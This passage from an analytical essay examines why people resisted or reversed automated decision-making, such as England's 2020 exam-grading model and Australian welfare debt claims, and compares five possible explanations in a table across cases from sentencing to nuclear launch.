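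On 13 August students learned that the model had lowered about 39% of the teachers' A-level grades. They protested in the streets, and within four days the government let everyone keep the teacher's grade if it was higher. The next year, teachers decided the grades without a model.

Ofqual had been right that teachers were generous. After the reversal, about 38% of A-level grades were an A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019. The public preferred grades from people even though those grades were probably less consistent with earlier years, as one would expect if the human-authority norm doesn't depend on accuracy. But students also had an obvious interest in higher grades, so a model that raised 39% of grades might have met little protest.

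Both reversals followed large, sudden changes. Hundreds of thousands of students received a computed grade on the same morning, and the Australian agency went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week. The theory of creeping normalization predicts that people will resist changes this large, so these cases don't show that people would have resisted smaller ones.

### What might explain the resistance

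Five features could explain why people kept these decisions or took them back.

| Decision | Irreversible harm | Rare use | Visible individual decision | Profession with a veto | Law or policy that names a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous attacks on people | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | Vaguely |
| Air defence against missiles | Yes | Mostly | No | No | Vaguely |
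| Criminal sentencing | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australian welfare debts | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |
| English exam grades in 2020 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Irreversible harm as an explanation fits nuclear weapons best, since nobody can correct a mistaken launch. It doesn't fit air defence, where militaries delegated decisions even though deaths caused by a mistake are just as irreversible. It also doesn't explain the exam grades, which the government was able to change within a week.

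Rare use matters because a machine that seldom acts can't build up a record of successes. Militaries have used nuclear weapons in war only twice, in August 1945, so no country could build confidence as NASA did, by treating each safe flight as evidence that the next would be safe. But rarity doesn't explain every refusal, since courts sentence people every day and judges still decide. Air-defence systems also seldom fire in combat, though their operators can test them on targets, which nobody can do with a decision to start a nuclear war.

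People may have resisted automated decisions about sentences, debts and grades because each visibly harmed a particular person, who could complain. But banks automated loan decisions with little public resistance, even though a refused loan also affects one person, who gets a letter. Perhaps the refused applicants each thought they were alone, whereas the students all got their grades on the same day.

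Judges have the strongest veto of any group in the table, because they can ignore a score and only a higher court can correct them. Airline pilots have used their bargaining power to defend the second pilot's place in the cockpit. Teachers in England had no such power in 2020, and the grades they had given were restored because students protested. Anthropic tried to veto autonomous weapons, and the government set out to remove its power to do so.

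A law that names a human works best when it is specific. Sentencing law clearly gives the decision to a judge, while the Pentagon's directive mentions commanders and operators without saying how much they must do. But the law doesn't always determine whether people rely on automation. Australia withdrew its automated debt claims even though its law already allowed a computer to decide, and European data-protection law has not stopped lenders from relying heavily on scores.

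Six cases are too few to show which of these features matters. Five features, each present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and six cases cover at most six of them. The features also tend to occur together, since societies write laws and give professions power over the decisions they already consider serious. Researchers also pick such cases because people resisted. To separate the causes, a researcher would need cases that differ in only one feature, such as two American states with similar judges and the same risk score, where only one state's law requires the judge to give independent reasons for the sentence.
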